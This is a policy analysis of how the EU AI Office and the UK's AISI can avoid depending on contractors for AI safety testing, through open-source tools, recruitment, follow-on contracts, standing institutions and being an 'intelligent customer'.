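A public body depends less on a supplier if its tests run on software that anyone can use. AISI publishes Inspect under an open-source licence that lets others copy, change and sell the code. A contractor that builds tasks for Inspect can't keep control of them through its own software, because any competitor can install Inspect. AISI requires its cyber ranges to work with Inspect, which also makes it easier to change supplier.

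The cost of switching contractors can have a large effect on price. Suppose it would cost €200,000 to convert a set of tests from one contractor's private software to another's. The first contractor can charge almost €200,000 more than its competitor before switching saves the public body money. If both contractors use Inspect and a move costs only €30,000, the first contractor's advantage shrinks to that amount.

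Officials can publish the program that runs a task as open-source software and keep the task and its answers secret. They need to check the licences of any code the contractor has reused. GCA warns buyers that an open licence for new work must be compatible with the licences of any open-source material in that work.

Institutes that share a tool also depend to some extent on whoever maintains it. If AISI stopped maintaining Inspect, other institutes could keep developing the existing code, but they would have to find programmers who understood it. The AI Office could prepare by having a few of its own staff contribute improvements now. This would take some of their time, but it would give them practice with the software that many of their tests will use.

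### Staff

The most direct way to keep knowledge is to employ people who have it. Most of the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. The unit may find it harder to judge work on biology or manipulation than work on cyber security.

The AI Office hopes to recruit contract agents in 2027 on one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The recruitment depends on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission can postpone or stop it.

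Some of these jobs match the gaps described above. Technology specialists would build and run tests. Operations specialists might manage contracts, documents and the team's shared knowledge. Someone who started in July 2027 would have about 18 months to learn from the contractors before the end of 2028, and could stay until mid-2033. But the first one-year contract would end in July 2028, when the contractors were preparing their last deliverables. If its renewal were delayed, the Office could lose the person who was supposed to take over.

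The rules also require applicants to be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a selection test. An American or British evaluator with ideal experience can't apply, though an EU citizen who works for an evaluation organisation abroad can.

Relying on one specialist per subject is risky. Assuming that people leave independently, if each of five specialists has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 67% chance that at least one subject loses its only expert. With two specialists in each subject, the chance that any subject loses both falls to 18%. Ten specialists would be a quarter of the current safety unit, so employing them would be expensive but possible.

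### Follow-on contracts

Some framework contracts let a public body extend the work if it can't replace a contractor in time. Under the European Data Protection Supervisor's terms, a contractor can spend up to six months after the framework expires finishing services that the buyer has already ordered. Continuing to work after the end date doesn't renew the framework, so officials can't rely on an informal understanding.

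DSIT's work with Avella Security shows how one short extension can lead to another. In October 2025, the department awarded the company a three-month contract worth £98,736. According to DSIT (2025), Avella was transferring its knowledge of cyber security to a permanent member of staff.

Stotles' *Service of a cyber security expert (Amended)* appears to describe the same award but gives a value of £164,560, exactly five thirds of the original figure. Extending the contract from three months to five at the same monthly price of £32,912 would explain the increase. If the contract paid for one full-time expert, that monthly price is about three times the cost of a researcher at the rate assumed earlier. A department might reasonably pay such a premium for a few months, but not for years.

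DSIT justified the direct award by arguing that a new supplier's services would be incompatible with the existing ones and cause disproportionate technical difficulties. That argument is more convincing for a computer system than for teaching a colleague. DSIT also published the required transparency notice only after the award, which it blamed on an administrative oversight.

In June 2026 Avella received the short-term contract to continue supporting AISI. This time DSIT published the transparency notice on 16 June, six days before the award notice.

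The notices for the earlier award don't mention AISI, so the two awards may have covered different work and don't prove that the transfer of knowledge failed. But a public body that pays for such a transfer should check whether it worked, for example by having the permanent employee do the job alone for two weeks while the contractor is still available. A follow-on contract is most useful when it includes that check and a date for the next competition.

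### Standing institutions

A third option is to give the work to an organisation that will outlast any single project. In January 2026 DSIT chose the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's government-owned measurement institute, to host the Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT values the four-year contract, which starts in April 2026, at £10.5 million before tax, or about £2.6 million a year. That would pay for around 20 researchers if the centre spent nothing on computing.

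The centre will research good ways to evaluate AI, especially highly capable systems, and help companies that develop products for testing AI. It will also coordinate knowledge sharing among testers in Britain and abroad. NPL has more than a century of experience in keeping measurements comparable as instruments change, and the same problem arises with AI tests whose software keeps changing.

But DSIT has not asked the centre to look after AISI's private tests, and its work for industry might make that awkward, because a company that gets help with a testing product shouldn't learn which questions AISI plans to ask. The centre's funding also runs out in March 2030. NPL will almost certainly still exist then, but it may have to move the centre's staff to other projects if the government doesn't renew the contract.

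The EU's plan is more ambitious but at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises a call in 2027 to set up an EU capacity for evaluating AI models. This capacity must cover cyber security and could also cover biotechnology and other fields. The Commission notes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and it wants some of that expertise and infrastructure to be in the EU.

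This capacity would give developers a European option for the external evaluations that the Code of Practice can require. The AI Office would also benefit, because developers must send it any available reports from these evaluations. The new body would not certify that a model complies with the law. It would also be separate from a testing platform that two EU bodies are due to develop by the end of 2026 to show hospitals, power companies and others how well AI can defend their systems.

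The plan sets no budget or legal form for the evaluation capacity, and both will affect its independence. If developers pay it for each evaluation, it will have the same reason as any other evaluator to avoid upsetting its customers. If the Commission pays, the capacity won't depend on developers' goodwill, but it will compete for money with the AI Office's own staff.

Access to models is another weak point. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the AI cybersecurity action plan as mostly recommendations and says Brussels relies on negotiation to get access to American models. An evaluator that developers hire can test only what they show it, unless the Commission also appoints it as an independent expert.

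If the Commission moves quickly, a new team could overlap with the old contractors. A call that opened in July 2027 and took nine months, as the six-lot tender did, would put a new team in place by April 2028, about nine months before the sociotechnical contract ends. That team could then run the old contractors' tests while the people who wrote them were still available to answer questions. A year's delay would remove the overlap.

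### The intelligent customer

Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The operator of a nuclear power station uses many contractors but remains responsible for safety. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore expects it to be an "intelligent customer", which means knowing when it needs outside work, specifying and supervising that work, and judging whether the result is good enough. For example, an operator can hire a specialist to inspect a weld, but it needs someone on its staff who understands what a bad weld would mean for the reactor.

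Applied to AI testing, the idea suggests the following division.

| Work | What a public body can buy | What it needs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | Expert estimates, calculations, reviews | The choice of which harms matter and where to set the threshold |
| Automated tests | Tasks, graders, simulated networks | The ability to run the tests and recognise a poor result |
| Studies with people | Participants, laboratories, analysis | The question, the main measure and the judgement of what the result means |
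| Red-teaming | Attackers and new methods of attack | Control of the findings and the decision on whom to warn |
| Monitoring | Searches, summaries, alerts | The decision to investigate |
| Enforcement | Technical evidence | The legal decision |

Under the AI Act, only the Commission can decide to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, but no rule requires officials to understand the evidence behind a fine. A public body could lose that understanding without noticing.

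Officials don't need to repeat all of a contractor's work to judge it. Suppose 30 of 300 delivered tasks are broken. An official who tries 20 of them at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one broken task, and can then refuse to approve the delivery until the contractor has checked the rest. Trying the 20 tasks takes a few days for someone who can tell a broken task from a hard one.

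Learning by watching the contractor can be difficult. Under the European External Action Service's terms, the contractor's staff may not take direct instructions from EU officials, which keeps them from becoming, in effect, civil servants. So an official can't just ask an engineer to spend the afternoon explaining a grader. The specification should include training sessions and joint test runs, so that the contractor has to plan and provide them.

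### The dispute over outsourcing

Critics of outsourcing would doubt that a public body can stay an intelligent customer for long. The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that governments lose the ability to learn when consultants do the difficult work. Officials then know less about the next problem and have to hire consultants again. AI testing seems vulnerable to this, because much of the skill comes from running tests that fail and finding out why.

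Some evidence supports the general worry. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (2019), Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that higher spending on consultants was associated with lower efficiency. Struggling hospitals may be more likely to call in consultants, so the study can't fully separate cause from effect. Management consultants advising a hospital on its organisation also do a very different job from a laboratory testing whether AI helps novices with biology.

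*External consultants at the European Commission* (European Court of Auditors, 2022) is more relevant because it audits the Commission itself. It examined the use of outside consultants, studies and research, for which the Commission had committed about €2.7 billion between 2017 and 2020. It found that the Commission didn't sufficiently monitor the risks of conflicts of interest or of becoming too dependent on suppliers. The AI Office works within the same institution's practices and has far fewer suppliers to choose from. But the audit predates the Office's contracts and covers mostly ordinary consultancy, so it identifies risks to watch for without showing that anything has gone wrong with those contracts.

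The opposing argument is that governments have no realistic alternative to contracting out, since they can't hire quickly enough. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that about half the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Specialists in testing advanced AI are scarcer still. If the AI Office had waited to recruit its own experts on biological weapons, hacking and manipulation, it would probably have begun enforcement in August 2026 with fewer tests.

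A shortage of applicants is a strong reason to buy work now, but a weaker reason to buy the same work again in 2029. The shortage can result from low pay, slow selection and one-year contracts, all of which a government can change. If the Commission could have found the researchers, it could have spent its tender budget on employing about 20 of its own instead.

AISI is the best evidence that outsourcing doesn't have to weaken the state. It has bought tens of millions of pounds' worth of research and services while building a large technical staff, which wrote Inspect and published many of the results described here. Its experience suggests that contracts can add to a capable team, but doesn't show that they can replace one. AISI also had advantages that few public bodies share, including a much larger budget than its American counterpart.

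The AI Office could check each year whether its staff are learning to run the tests it buys. They would choose one test from each of the five risk areas and try to run it on a new model without the contractor's help. If they managed one of the five in 2027 and four in 2028, they would be learning from the contractors' work. If they still managed only one in 2028, the Office would have a few months to ask for more training before the contractors' obligations ended.
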